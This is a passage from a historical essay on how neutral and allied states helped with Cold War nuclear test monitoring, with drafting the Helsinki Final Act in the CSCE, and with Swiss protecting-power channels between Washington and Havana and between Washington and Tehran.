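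The data centre in Vienna locates events and can filter out those that are clearly natural, but each government decides for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. The centre therefore has less authority than the scientific commission that the eight nonaligned states proposed in their 1962 memorandum, which would have reported its own assessment. Governments without seismologists may find the raw data hard to use.

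The treaty has not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Inspectors cannot visit suspicious sites until the treaty is in force, but the stations already operate and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

### A NATO member at the centre of the work

Norway was a founding member of NATO, and the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid to build and run its large array under an agreement of June 1968. The array was built in southeastern Norway, where the rock carries signals from the Soviet test sites well, and originally had 22 clusters of seismometers spread over 110 kilometres. The agreement allowed Norway to share the data openly, and scientists from neutral countries soon took an interest. Dahlman, for example, presented *Seismological Array Stations and Global Seismicity*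 (1972) at a symposium for the array's opening.

Ringdal directed NORSAR, the institute that ran the array, from 1977 to 1997, so for two decades the Soviet Union and its allies worked with a scientific secretary whose laboratory got most of its money from the Pentagon. In 1985 NORSAR showed diplomats and scientists from 41 countries a new array of 25 instruments, only about three kilometres across, that could locate events from its own recordings. Other countries copied the design. Chinese experts visited in 1986 and Soviet experts in 1987, and according to a Norwegian diplomat, one of the Soviet visitors called the equipment "amazing".

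NORSAR's data also helped settle a dispute between the superpowers. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests were larger. The dispute arose partly because the rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much more of a P wave than the older, harder rock in Kazakhstan. When the two governments exploded devices of similar size in 1988, a Norwegian station measured magnitudes of 5.1 for Nevada and 6.9 for Kazakhstan, which means the waves from Kazakhstan were about sixty times as high after allowing for distance. NORSAR's scientists had already found that a slower wave, Lg, gave a more reliable estimate, and the Lg estimate for the Soviet explosion was within the limit. Ringdal and colleagues are describing their own success, but other scientists reached the same conclusion about Soviet compliance by different methods.

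Neutrality could even be a handicap. ARPA first considered building an array in northern Finland, but it met political resistance and instead paid Norway to build the array near Karasjok in 1987. An American-funded station close to the Soviet border would have been awkward for Finland, which had treaty obligations to Moscow. Finland did build an array in the south with Norwegian help, and ARPA later paid for the link that sent its data to Norway.

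### The six-nation offer

In the mid-1980s the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to monitor nuclear tests themselves. Greece belonged to NATO, so the six were not strictly a neutral group. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in the summer of 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that in October the six asked both superpowers to stop testing for twelve months and said they could help arrange third-party verification.

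They set out the details at Ixtapa, Mexico, on 7 August 1986. The text, in the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 14 de agosto de 1986 dirigida al Secretario General* (1986), contains a plan that they said they could start at once and run for a first year:

- **Test sites.** Five to eight linked stations would surround each of the three main test sites: Nevada, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. They could detect explosions well below a kiloton.
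- **The rest of each country.** Observers from the six would work at 20 to 30 existing stations in the United States and as many in the Soviet Union, to check that the operators ran the instruments properly and reported everything.
- **Inspections.** Experts from the six would take part in visits to places where shallow earthquakes or large chemical explosions might look like nuclear tests.

The plan called for 15 to 24 new stations and for observers at 40 to 60 existing ones. All eight governments would have the data. The six governments also suggested that the superpowers supply each other with some of the instruments, so that neither had to rely wholly on third parties.

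Reagan preferred a different approach. In March 1986, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), he had offered to show Soviet scientists a method called CORRTEX during an American test in Nevada. CORRTEX measures an explosion's size from the speed of its shock wave, using a cable in the ground nearby. It could help to enforce the 150-kiloton limit, but it could not verify a complete test ban. In Alfonsín, Papandreu and colleagues' *Mensaje de los jefes de Estado y de Gobierno* (1986), the six leaders thanked Reagan for his "detailed and concrete" ideas and asked for a meeting between their experts and those of the superpowers, but the United States went on testing.

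The six had not addressed Britain, but a British minister told parliament that the government doubted anyone could adequately verify a moratorium, even with the six's help. The minister said third parties might have a part in verifying a permanent ban (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 December 1985 vol 88 c202W*, 1985).

Gorbachev was much more welcoming. He had already announced that verification would be no obstacle. On 18 August, eleven days after the Ixtapa meeting, he extended the Soviet halt for a third time, in a statement whose German text is *Dritte Verlängerung des einseitigen Atomtest-Moratoriums der UdSSR* (1986). It was easy for him to welcome verification while Washington refused to stop testing, much as it had been easy for Moscow to accept the eight-nation memorandum in 1962. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, so the six never had a joint moratorium to monitor. Meeting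 in Stockholm in January 1988, they suggested that the United Nations do the monitoring instead, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call*.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

By the time the six published their plan, American scientists were already recording tremors near Semipalatinsk for a private project of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The physicist Thomas Cochran, who negotiated the project, recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that he formally proposed it in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and that his Soviet partner, Evgeny Velikhov, had government approval for the basic idea within six days. The council raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres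 from the test site.

Soviet leaders had political reasons to agree. In the *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated the day the first station opened, the party's Central Committee backed the project and told the propaganda department to publicise it on television and in Pravda. But the project also gave American scientists access that Soviet governments had refused to Western inspectors for decades.

The access had limits. When Soviet tests resumed, a military official flew to each station before a test to shut down and seal the instruments, and delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. The Americans could therefore look for secret tests but could not record announced ones. The Reagan administration, meanwhile, would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a CORRTEX demonstration. Cochran, who campaigned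 for a test ban, saw this as obstruction by a government that did not want one. His reading is still plausible, because the visa conditions had nothing to do with the seismologists' work.

The project casts some doubt on the idea that rivals need neutral monitors. Once Moscow wanted to open its territory, it could invite American citizens, whose findings were likely to carry more weight in Congress than those of Swedes or Tanzanians. The six offered a much larger system, including observers at ordinary stations across both countries. But American unwillingness to stop testing prevented a test ban in 1986, and a more impartial monitor could not have changed that.

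### What neutrality added to the science

Swedish seismologists were very good, but so were the Norwegians. By their own account, the Norwegians designed the array that other countries copied and the method that the Arlington centre used to combine detections from many stations. Sharing data did not require neutrality either. Norway's agreement with Washington allowed it to share its recordings.

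Sweden's status mattered more in Geneva. Sweden had held a seat at the disarmament talks since 1962 as one of the eight nonaligned members, while Norway was still an observer when the expert group began. Sweden could therefore propose the group in its own name. Canada also had a seat and capable seismologists and could have made the same proposal, but the Soviet Union was slow to join even a Swedish group and might have taken longer to join a Canadian one.

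The unanimous choice of Dahlman in 1983 is better evidence. Both blocs agreed on a chairman when they agreed on little else, and a chairman from NATO would probably have prompted demands for one from the Warsaw Pact as well. Moscow may also have accepted a Norwegian secretary more easily because he served under a Swede. There is no sign that the Soviet Union insisted on this arrangement, though, so neutrality probably made the group easier to run without being essential to it.

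Ringdal and colleagues write that the data centres went to countries with the interest, money and staff, and that Norway could not afford one. This is a plainer explanation for Stockholm's centre than its apparent role as a neutral counterweight to those in Moscow and Arlington. By 1995, with the Cold War over, the group was content with a single centre near Washington, an arrangement it is hard to imagine the Soviet Union accepting in 1984.

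Sweden's independence from American funding may have mattered as much as its neutrality. In 1976 ARPA changed its research priorities and cut Norway's array from 22 clusters to seven. In the 1990s it handed the cost of the smaller arrays to Norway, and NORSAR had to look for new money. Sweden paid for its own station at Hagfors, so Washington could not close it by changing policy. A NATO member could also have paid for its own station, but few had as strong a reason to as Sweden, which could not count on an ally's data.

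Data from Russia have since become harder to get. NORSAR received recordings from a station at Apatity, in northwest Russia, from 1992 until 2020, when Russian rules stopped the transmission. The rules covered all foreign organisations, so a Swedish institute would have lost access too. Hagfors has remained one of the treaty's 120 auxiliary stations since Sweden joined NATO.

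## Austria, Finland and the neutral group in East–West talks

Austria and Finland had fewer instruments to offer than Sweden, but each had a capital where American and Soviet officials could meet. In the 1970s they also helped draft texts for the largest East–West negotiation of the Cold War, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The rivals could usually have met elsewhere, but the neutral drafters would have been harder to replace. They were, however, far from impartial about what they drafted.

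### Vienna and Helsinki as venues

Vienna became an East–West meeting place soon after the occupying troops left. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert material to weapons, set up its headquarters there in 1957 with both superpowers as members. Kennedy and Khrushchev met there on 3 and 4 June 1961 for their only summit. American and Soviet negotiators opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki and Vienna until May 1972. NATO and Warsaw Pact states began talks in Vienna in October 1973 on cutting their forces in central Europe.

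Austria and Finland supplied little beyond security and a city where neither side was the other's guest. Kennedy and Khrushchev spent one day at the American ambassador's residence and the other at the Soviet embassy, and the SALT delegations also alternated between their embassies. The venue had little effect on the results. The 1961 summit ended in a quarrel over Berlin, and East Germany began building the Wall ten weeks later. SALT produced agreements, but Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, broke its main deadlock in private talks with Dobrynin in Washington. The talks on troop cuts went on for more than fifteen years without producing a treaty.

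The hosts gained much more than they gave. Austria built a large complex for the atomic agency and other United Nations bodies, opened it in 1979 and charged them one schilling a year in rent. In return it got jobs, prestige and resident foreign officials whose governments would not want Vienna attacked. Finland hosted the closing summit of the CSCE in 1975. The British ambassador, Thomas Elliott, wrote home that the Finns had long felt like "an almost forgotten nation in an isolated corner of Europe". Bürgisser and Zala published his report in *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, a collection of 104 documents.

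A government eager to host talks is also open to pressure. On 17 April 1970, the day after SALT first moved to Vienna, the Soviet Politburo decided to make more use of Austria's interest in conferences and international organisations to influence Austrian policy. Anna Graf-Steiner found the decision in the Russian archives and describes it in a chapter of Hechenblaikner and Brait's *Freedom and Security*.

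The 1986 Reykjavik summit is the best evidence that a host need not be neutral. Iceland was a founding member of NATO and had an American air base at Keflavik, yet Gorbachev suggested it in a letter to Reagan that September, proposing a quick meeting there or in London. The two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons but failed because of a dispute over American missile defences. They still made enough progress on medium-range missiles to sign a treaty the following year.

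Gorbachev was unusually relaxed about meeting in NATO countries, but Khrushchev had also gone to a NATO capital, Paris, for a summit in 1960. That summit collapsed because the Soviet Union had just shot down an American spy plane. Permanent organisations have also worked without neutral hosts. The United Nations has its headquarters in New York, and the Soviet Union belonged to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in Paris. Neutral capitals spared the rivals an argument about where to meet, which is useful when relations are bad, but hosting alone is weak evidence that neutral states were indispensable.

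### Finland's offer of May 1969

The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since 1954, mainly to get the West to confirm the borders and governments that the Second World War had left in eastern Europe. The Warsaw Pact repeated the proposal in Budapest on 17 March 1969, seven months after its armies invaded Czechoslovakia. Western governments were suspicious, and Moscow looked for a neutral state to take up the idea.

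The Soviet Union approached Austria and Finland at about the same time. Graf-Steiner recounts that on 17 April a Soviet diplomat told the Austrian ambassador in Moscow that Austria, as a neutral state, should be doing something about the conference. That same week the Bulgarian leader, Todor Zhivkov, offered to support Austria if it wanted to host. Chancellor Josef Klaus apparently thought that Austria could not call a conference without the support of both superpowers. In Helsinki, the Soviet ambassador asked the Finnish foreign minister, Ahti Karjalainen, to "make a start".

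Moscow was pressing Finland to recognise East Germany, and recognition would have damaged Finland's relations with West Germany. Jaakko Iloniemi, who later led the Finnish delegation, says in an interview in Němcová's *CSCE Testimonies* (2013) that this pressure was the original reason for Finland's initiative for the conference. As long as Finland was sounding out governments about a conference that would deal with Germany, it could tell Moscow that recognition had to wait.

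Finland's memorandum of 5 May 1969 changed the Soviet proposal for a European security conference in ways that mattered to the West. Finland sent it to the European states and also to the United States and Canada, which the Warsaw Pact did not formally agree to include until June 1970. Finland set no preconditions, insisted on careful preparation, and promised that attending would not imply recognition of any state, so West Germany could take part alongside East Germany without recognizing it.

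Most governments replied cautiously but politely. Many Western and neutral governments said that the United States had to attend, and several saw the division of Germany as an obstacle. Kissinger told Nixon that a grand conference would be futile at that stage, and possibly dangerous. The West then made the Soviet Union wait for more than three years. Western governments first wanted talks on conventional forces and substantial progress on Germany and Berlin, according to SHR Monitor's *SHR Historical Context* (2026). West Germany signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970, and the four powers that had occupied Berlin reached an agreement on the city in 1971, all without Finland's involvement.

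Finland kept the proposal ready. In November 1970 it suggested that governments let the ambassadors they already had in Helsinki discuss the arrangements, which the Finns called an "ambassadors' tea party". According to Iloniemi, the point was to ask for as little commitment as possible, because a government that had only allowed its ambassador to attend a discussion across town had not agreed to a conference. Finland's roving ambassador, Ralph Enckell, made about fifty trips to foreign capitals in 1971 and 1972. The talks began on 22 November 1972 at Dipoli, a student union building just outside Helsinki, and lasted 199 days. By the time they ended, the two German states had settled their own relations and Finland had recognised both.

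Another neutral state could have made the same offer. Shortly after the Finnish memorandum, a Soviet diplomat told the Austrian ambassador he was sorry it had not come from Austria. An offer from a member of either alliance is harder to imagine. If Poland had made it, the West would have treated it as a repeat of the Budapest proposal. A NATO member would first have had to clear the terms with its allies, some of whom did not want a conference.

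### Thirty-five states and no votes

Foreign ministers opened the conference in Helsinki in July 1973, diplomats drafted its texts in Geneva from that September until July 1975, and the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The Final Act is a set of political promises and has no legal force. Its authors sorted the subjects into "baskets":

- **Basket I:** ten principles for relations between states, and measures to reduce the fear of surprise attack
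- **Basket II:** trade, science, technology and the environment
- **Basket III:** contacts between people, information, culture and education
- **Basket IV:** what would happen after the conference

Fifteen of the states belonged to NATO and seven to the Warsaw Pact. The other thirteen ranged from Sweden to the Holy See. All 35 had agreed to decide everything by consensus, so any delegation could block a text. Elliott reported that this made the neutrals much more willing to speak up and keep speaking. He enjoyed hearing Soviet diplomats defend their country's domestic policies, in front of their allies, against criticism from Liechtenstein. The rule also caused delays, because Malta used it to hold up everyone else with demands about the Mediterranean.

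Because neither alliance could outvote the other, somebody had to write texts that both would accept. The neutrals began with clerical work. In January 1973 the Swiss sorted all the proposals made at Dipoli into a single document, which allowed detailed discussion to start. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden then coordinated the work on the security chapter. Coordinators had no power to impose anything. They met the delegations informally, in small groups, and looked for wording to replace the rival phrases in square brackets in the draft. Helmut Liedermann of Austria did this for human contacts, the most sensitive part of Basket III, and held many of the meetings in his delegation's offices.

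In 1974 the four European neutrals joined Yugoslavia, Cyprus and Malta in writing a common proposal on military measures. Dodis (2025), the research centre that publishes Switzerland's diplomatic documents, dates the "N+N group" of neutral and nonaligned states from that year. The members wanted advance notice of large manoeuvres for their own security, because the invasion of Czechoslovakia had begun under cover of manoeuvres and they had no allies to warn them of another invasion. According to an American summary held by the Ford Library Museum, the smaller European countries urged these measures.

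Iloniemi asked a Soviet negotiator, Lev Mendelevich, why Moscow was reluctant to announce smaller manoeuvres. Mendelevich replied that a German division and an American one made two NATO divisions, but a Soviet division and a Polish one made "zero divisions". This was the sort of private information that makes a go-between valuable in Kydd's theory. Iloniemi wrote the remark down but told nobody, because it could have ruined Mendelevich. The final terms were weak. States would voluntarily give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops.

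### A dispute over national laws

The group's most important compromise concerned a few words about national laws. At Dipoli, the Austrians had drafted a preamble for Basket III that contained almost no restrictions. When detailed drafting began in Geneva, the Soviet Union wanted the preamble to mention sovereign equality and non-interference, and its allies wanted it to mention respect for each state's laws and customs. The nine members of the European Community refused, because if a promise to reunite families applied only within national law, a government could keep it and still refuse every exit visa.

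By the summer of 1974 the conference was stuck. Finland proposed a formula that the United States and the Soviet Union had privately agreed on, but the Nine were not satisfied with it. At the end of July the N+N group presented a "package deal" that distributed the disputed ideas among different parts of the Final Act, and both sides accepted it.

| Where it went | What the Final Act says | Whom it helped |
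| --- | --- | --- |
| Preamble to Basket III | Cooperation should respect the ten principles of Basket I as a whole | Both sides, because the principles include non-interference and human rights |
| Principle I, on sovereignty | Each state has the "right to determine its laws and regulations" | The Soviet Union |
| Principle X, on good faith | In using that right, states will obey international law and will also "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act | The West |

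The position of the Final Act's reference to national laws mattered more than its content. If it had been in the preamble to Basket III, it would have qualified every promise that followed. It went into Principle I instead, where it only stated a right that nobody denied, and Principle X then limited how states could use that right. The wording of Principle I is in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy of the Final Act.

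Historians still describe the bargain differently. Bürgisser and Zala write that Basket III became subject to sovereignty and non-interference, as Moscow wished, and also to human rights. Maximilian Graf, in his chapter on Liedermann in Hechenblaikner and Brait, says that the Soviet Union failed to get its demands into the preamble and that the West's only concession was the reference to national laws in Basket I. The signed text supports both accounts, because the preamble names neither non-interference nor human rights but incorporates both by referring to all ten principles.

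The compromise did not change Soviet practice for some time. Liedermann, by then ambassador in Moscow, reported in December 1981 that the authorities still placed their own laws above the Final Act, contrary to its terms, and that people who applied to join relatives abroad often lost their jobs. But he could at least cite a text the Soviet Union had signed, and Soviet and East European dissidents cited it too.

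The neutrals deserve only part of the credit for the Final Act. Graf himself thinks that the superpowers removed the most serious obstacles. One was the wording of a sentence saying that states could change their borders peacefully, which West Germany needed to keep reunification possible. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the wording in March 1975 without consulting the other Western governments, and Italian diplomats complained bitterly. British diplomats attributed the results in Basket III mainly to Western unity and Soviet impatience. Leonid Brezhnev wanted a summit that summer, so Western governments refused to fix a date until he made concessions.

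The package deal is the strongest case for the group because Washington and Moscow had already agreed on a formula and could not get the Nine to accept it. The neutrals' version may well have borrowed from that formula, but it was the one that all 35 states could accept.

### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

Basket IV committed the 35 states to meet again and review how well they were keeping their promises. The first review meeting opened in Belgrade in October 1977. The Warsaw Pact governments had agreed beforehand to make no more concessions, while the American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, raised the cases of individual dissidents by name. The N+N group tried to produce a substantial closing document and failed. The short final text did little more than set the next meeting, which the Soviet Union accepted despite months of criticism. The historian Benjamin Gilde, whom Graf quotes, considers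 the agreement to meet again the most important achievement of Belgrade and gives most of the credit to the Austrian delegation.

The meeting in Madrid began in November 1980, a year after relations had broken down over Afghanistan and new nuclear missiles in Europe. This time Moscow wanted a European disarmament conference, and it offered concessions on family reunification, marriages and foreign journalists to get it. The N+N group presented a complete draft of a closing document on 16 December 1981. Poland's government had declared martial law three days earlier, and the United States was no longer willing to sign. Moscow liked the draft and blamed Washington for the delay.

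The delegations adjourned for much of 1982. According to Hermann Wentker, also in Hechenblaikner and Brait, the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, persuaded the Americans not to give up on the talks. When the delegations returned, they had the neutrals' draft to work from, which the group revised in March 1983. Spain's prime minister, whose country had joined NATO the year before, proposed the last compromises. Malta, a member of the N+N group, then delayed the conclusion for weeks over Mediterranean security. The states adopted the document in September 1983. It provided for a conference in Stockholm on military confidence-building and another review meeting in Vienna.

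scilog's *Where Cold War warriors talked to one another* considers keeping the channels open to have been the central achievement of both Belgrade and Madrid. At Madrid the neutrals shared that work with a NATO government. Genscher could argue with Washington as an ally, which no neutral minister could do, while the neutrals could write a text that Moscow did not have to treat as NATO's.

Two smaller meetings show the limits of what a neutral draft could achieve by itself. At a meeting on human rights in Ottawa in 1985, the N+N group offered a compromise and the Eastern side rejected it. The group offered another at a meeting on human contacts in Bern in 1986. The Soviet delegation accepted it and brought its allies along, and the West Europeans wanted it, but the United States rejected it as too full of loopholes. The group did much the same work at both meetings, and failed each time because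 a superpower preferred no document to the one on offer.

At the Vienna meeting, from November 1986 to January 1989, the superpowers wanted a closing document, and the neutral group played a smaller and less united role. The Graduate Institute Geneva's *The CSCE Follow-up Meeting in Vienna (1986-1989)*, the outline of a research project on the group, identifies a joint Austrian and Swiss draft of July 1987 as perhaps the group's most significant contribution. Most of the draft's human rights provisions went into the closing document. But only two states wrote the draft, and they broadly agreed with the West on human rights, so it was closer to advocacy than to mediation.

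The neutrals had little to bargain with on military questions, because the main issue was how to cut the tanks and troops of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and they belonged to neither. They also disagreed among themselves about disarmament. The Eastern side, meanwhile, was no longer united. Michael Gehler, who compared the closing documents of all the meetings for Hechenblaikner and Brait, finds that the talks made significant progress only after the middle of 1988, mainly because Gorbachev's government made concessions and pressed East Germany and Romania to do the same. By then, mediators had much smaller differences to resolve. The closing document of these talks recognised people's right to leave their country and return to it. It also adopted a European Community proposal for a procedure by which one state could raise human rights violations in another.

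### Western sympathies and "Finlandization"

The neutral drafters were known to lean towards the West. Graf describes Austria's diplomats as "Western actors in neutral clothes". In early 1974 the Canadian delegation planned to rally as much neutral support as possible against the Warsaw Pact on Basket III. The Swiss had privately acknowledged in 1972 that the conference's "real laboratory" was in NATO and the European Community. Fischer and colleagues point out that Austria and Finland, on the edge of Western Europe, were more exposed to Soviet pressure than Sweden and Switzerland, but this did not make Austria's delegates more cautious about human contacts.

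Moscow tolerated this because it needed a conclusion to the talks more than it needed impartial drafters, and it could check their wording itself. It could also bypass the drafters. In July 1973 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Vienna and signed a communiqué with Chancellor Bruno Kreisky. The communiqué endorsed the principles worked out in Helsinki but listed only those Moscow liked, such as non-interference, and left out human rights and the peaceful change of borders.

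A year later Kreisky went to the Soviet Union and publicly promised to do everything he could to bring the conference to a quick end. He then told a Soviet diplomat in Vienna that Basket III contained many small and unnecessary questions. His delegation in Geneva was fighting for those questions at the time, and officials in the Austrian foreign ministry were horrified. Kreisky seems to have cared more about holding further conferences than about the text of the first. The delegation carried on regardless, so the Soviet effort to win over the chancellor affected the text less than one might expect.

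Finland faced the more serious charge of "Finlandization", a word West Germans coined for a country that keeps its elections and market economy but lets Moscow decide how far its foreign policy can go. Some of them used it mainly to attack their own government's policy of reconciliation with the East, but there was plenty of evidence for the charge. Finland had delayed its trade agreement with the European Community at Brezhnev's request, and in January 1980 it abstained when the UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave Afghanistan. Kekkonen, the president who managed relations with Moscow, held office for more than a quarter of a century, and Iloniemi remembers his authority as practically unchallenged.

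Finland's record in the CSCE is mixed. Its initiative followed a Soviet request, and Iloniemi says the Finns' highest priority as hosts was never to put the conference at risk, which gave them little incentive to press Moscow on exit visas. But Finland used the initiative to resist a different Soviet demand, the recognition of East Germany, and it invited the Americans before the Warsaw Pact had agreed to include them. Moscow also had a reason to let Finland look independent. Khrushchev had given up the Soviet naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki, in 1956, and he wanted to point to a secure, neutral Finland when he asked the Americans to close their bases in Europe. A Finland that followed orders would have been useless for that purpose and as the sponsor of a conference. Finland abandoned neutrality altogether when it joined NATO in 2023.

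The United States had the least need of the neutral states. Kissinger told President Ford in August 1974 that Washington had "never wanted" the conference, and described its text as meaningless. Iloniemi liked George Vest, the head of the American delegation, and thought him too tactful to mention that Washington had its own channels to Moscow and did not really need intermediaries. Governments without such channels gained most from neutral drafting. Under the consensus rule, Belgium, Poland or Cyprus could refuse a text that the superpowers had agreed between themselves, so somebody had to find out what they would accept. In SALT, which had only two parties, nobody asked the Finns or the Austrians to help with the drafting.

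## Switzerland as a channel between enemies, and the European neutrals after 2022

The United States could manage without intermediaries in Moscow because it had an embassy there, but it had none in Havana after January 1961 or in Tehran after 1980. Switzerland represented it in both capitals as its protecting power, a state that looks after one country's interests in another when the two have broken relations. Ukraine wanted Switzerland to do the same for it in Moscow in 2022, but Russia refused.

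### How a protecting power works

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 turned older practice into written rules. A government that closes its embassy may entrust its property and citizens in the host country to a third state, if the host government accepts that state. Each hostile government makes its own choice. Switzerland acts for the United States in Iran, while Pakistan acts for Iran in the United States, according to The Local.

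*Talking to the Bearded Man* (Fischer, 2010) describes how Switzerland came to represent American interests in Cuba. American officials secretly asked the Swiss in October 1960 whether they would take on the role. President Eisenhower broke off relations on 3 January 1961, and two days later the Swiss government told its ambassador in Havana to ask for Cuba's consent. Cuba agreed the next day, after making sure that Washington would accept Czechoslovakia as Cuba's representative in the United States.

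Neither Cuba nor the United States seems to have thought that a protecting power had to be neutral. Cuba chose Czechoslovakia, a member of the Warsaw Pact. American diplomats in Havana had expected Washington to choose Britain, a NATO member with a large embassy there. The Swiss had an ambassador and one secretary. Fischer cannot tell how much Switzerland's neutrality influenced the American choice, but thinks its experience certainly did. Switzerland had represented 35 states at once during the Second World War.

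Nine Swiss officials replaced about sixty Americans. They visited American prisoners, issued visas, helped American citizens leave and delivered notes between the American and Cuban governments. Emil Stadelhofer, the Swiss ambassador from 1961 to 1966, came to know Fidel Castro well. In February 1964, when Cuban officials came to seize the old American embassy for their fishing ministry, he reportedly barred the door and told them they would have to get past him.

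Stadelhofer's largest task began in September 1965, when Castro announced that Cubans could leave for the United States by boat. Several people drowned in the rush, and both governments wanted an orderly alternative. Stadelhofer negotiated one with Castro, following State Department guidelines. Flights from Varadero to Miami began that December and had carried 260,737 people by April 1973, according to *The Untold Story of the U.S. and Cuba’s Middleman* (Hudson, 2015). Another embassy could perhaps have delivered the diplomatic notes, but few ambassadors could have negotiated with Castro in person.

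From 1977 American diplomats worked in Havana again, officially as a section of the Swiss embassy, and the Swiss had much less to do. The Swiss mandate ended on 20 July 2015, when the United States and Cuba reopened their embassies.

Demand for such work had fallen long before the war in Ukraine. Swissinfo's *How ‘messenger’ Switzerland deals with the US and Iran* reports 219 Swiss mandates in 1943–44, 24 in 1973 and seven around 2020. Two of those seven, representing Iran in Saudi Arabia and Saudi Arabia in Iran, ended in 2023, when the two countries restored relations.

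### A message to Havana in October 1962

The best-known story about the Cuban mandate comes from the memoirs of Edouard Brunner, who was a junior Swiss diplomat in Washington during the missile crisis. By his account, Secretary of State Dean Rusk called in the Swiss ambassador, August Lindt, at 2 p.m. on 22 October 1962. American aircraft would photograph Cuba that night by the light of flares, which sound like bombs when they go off, and Rusk wanted Castro to know it was not an air raid. Lindt telephoned Stadelhofer, who passed the message to Castro and confirmed this within an hour.

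Switzerland's foreign ministry, in the FDFA's *1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), still credits Stadelhofer with persuading Castro that the flights were harmless. The historian Christian Nünlist told Föhn (2015) that Cuban forces stayed calm that night because of the Swiss warning.

American records make the story hard to believe, at least for that date. Kennedy did not reveal that he knew about the missiles until he spoke on television at 7 p.m., and a warning to Castro that afternoon would have given the secret away. The National Security Council's *Executive Committee record of action, October 25* shows that three days after the speech he approved plans for a night flight with flares. According to the National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended the flight on 26 October and suggested telling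 the Cubans and Russians in advance. The record mentions no earlier warning through the Swiss. Rusk, who had supposedly arranged one, asked to postpone the flight so that it would not upset U Thant's talks. Kennedy delayed it, and Bundy (1962) noted in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* that the next night's mission did not take place either.

Brunner may have remembered a real message and given it the wrong date. Hudson, who quotes the same memoir, dates it to after Moscow had agreed to withdraw the missiles. Fischer found no document to support the story but thought it plausible. He doubted that the message did much good, because Soviet officers controlled the air defences around the missile sites. That objection is weaker for low-level American flights, since Cuban crews manned many of the guns that fired at them on 27 October.

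For its account, the FDFA cites a telegram to Stadelhofer from the Swiss Foreign Ministry (1962), dated 23 October, but the telegram does not mention flares. According to the telegram, Rusk took Lindt aside on the night of 22 October and made a different request, asking that his name not be associated with it. He wondered whether the Swiss ambassador in Havana could ask Castro, as if on the ambassador's own initiative, how Castro pictured Cuba's future. The ambassador might remind Castro that the United States could negotiate about anything if Cuba gave up its Soviet alliance and Soviet bases.

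The ministry forwarded the idea "with considerable reservation" and told Stadelhofer not to do anything conspicuous. He went to the Cuban foreign ministry on 24 October and found nobody who could help. The next day he cautiously raised the subject with the foreign minister, Raúl Roa, who was trying to arrange a meeting with Castro. On 27 October Lindt warned from Washington that separating Cuba from the Soviet Union would be impossible, and that trying would be dangerous for Swiss neutrality. In a second telegram, the Swiss Foreign Ministry (1962) told Stadelhofer to stop seeking an audience and to avoid even hinting at good offices.

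Stadelhofer spoke to Castro for about five minutes at a Soviet embassy reception on 7 November. Stadelhofer (1962) explains in *Letter from Swiss Ambassador to Cuba (Stadelhofer) to the Secretary General* that he could not raise anything important because Che Guevara and Cuba's president were listening.

The one message from that week that Swiss documents confirm therefore never reached Castro, partly because of concern for neutrality. Brazil, an American ally, was willing to present a similar proposal as its own. An ally may be more willing than a neutral state to carry a proposal that favours one side, because it has less of a reputation for impartiality to lose.

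Switzerland's clearest service in the crisis came afterwards, on 4 November, when Stadelhofer received the body of Major Rudolf Anderson, an American pilot shot down over Cuba. U Thant had persuaded Castro to release it.

### Washington and Tehran in January 2020

Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 1980. Its diplomats there handle passports and consular help for around 10,000 registered American and dual citizens, according to Swiss Review. They also carry messages, and Swissinfo quotes the rule for delivering them: "Nothing of me should be in the message." The messages have to stay confidential and get through at any hour.

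On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. According to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, the White House sent an encrypted message within hours to a fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy in Tehran, warning Iran not to escalate. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered it by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, early that morning.

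Five days later Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The Swiss embassy then sent Washington another encrypted fax. According to a New York Times report relayed by Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, the message was that Iran's retaliation would end there. The missiles killed no Americans, and President Trump responded with sanctions.

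The evidence here is better than the evidence for the flares in 1962, because American officials described the channel within days. One told The Wall Street Journal that the Swiss had "played a critical role to convey messages and avoid miscalculation" (reprinted in The Washington Times, 2020). Crisis Group's *The Urgent Need for a U.S.-Iran Hotline* (2020) also concludes that the channel helped stop the crisis from escalating.

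The outcome may not have depended on the faxes. Zarif announced on Twitter that Iran had "concluded proportionate measures", and thirteen minutes later Trump tweeted "all is well!" Tweets are partly meant for the sender's own public, so a private message with the same content probably still helped officials judge whether Iran had finished retaliating. But if the missiles had killed Americans, a Swiss fax might not have prevented further escalation.

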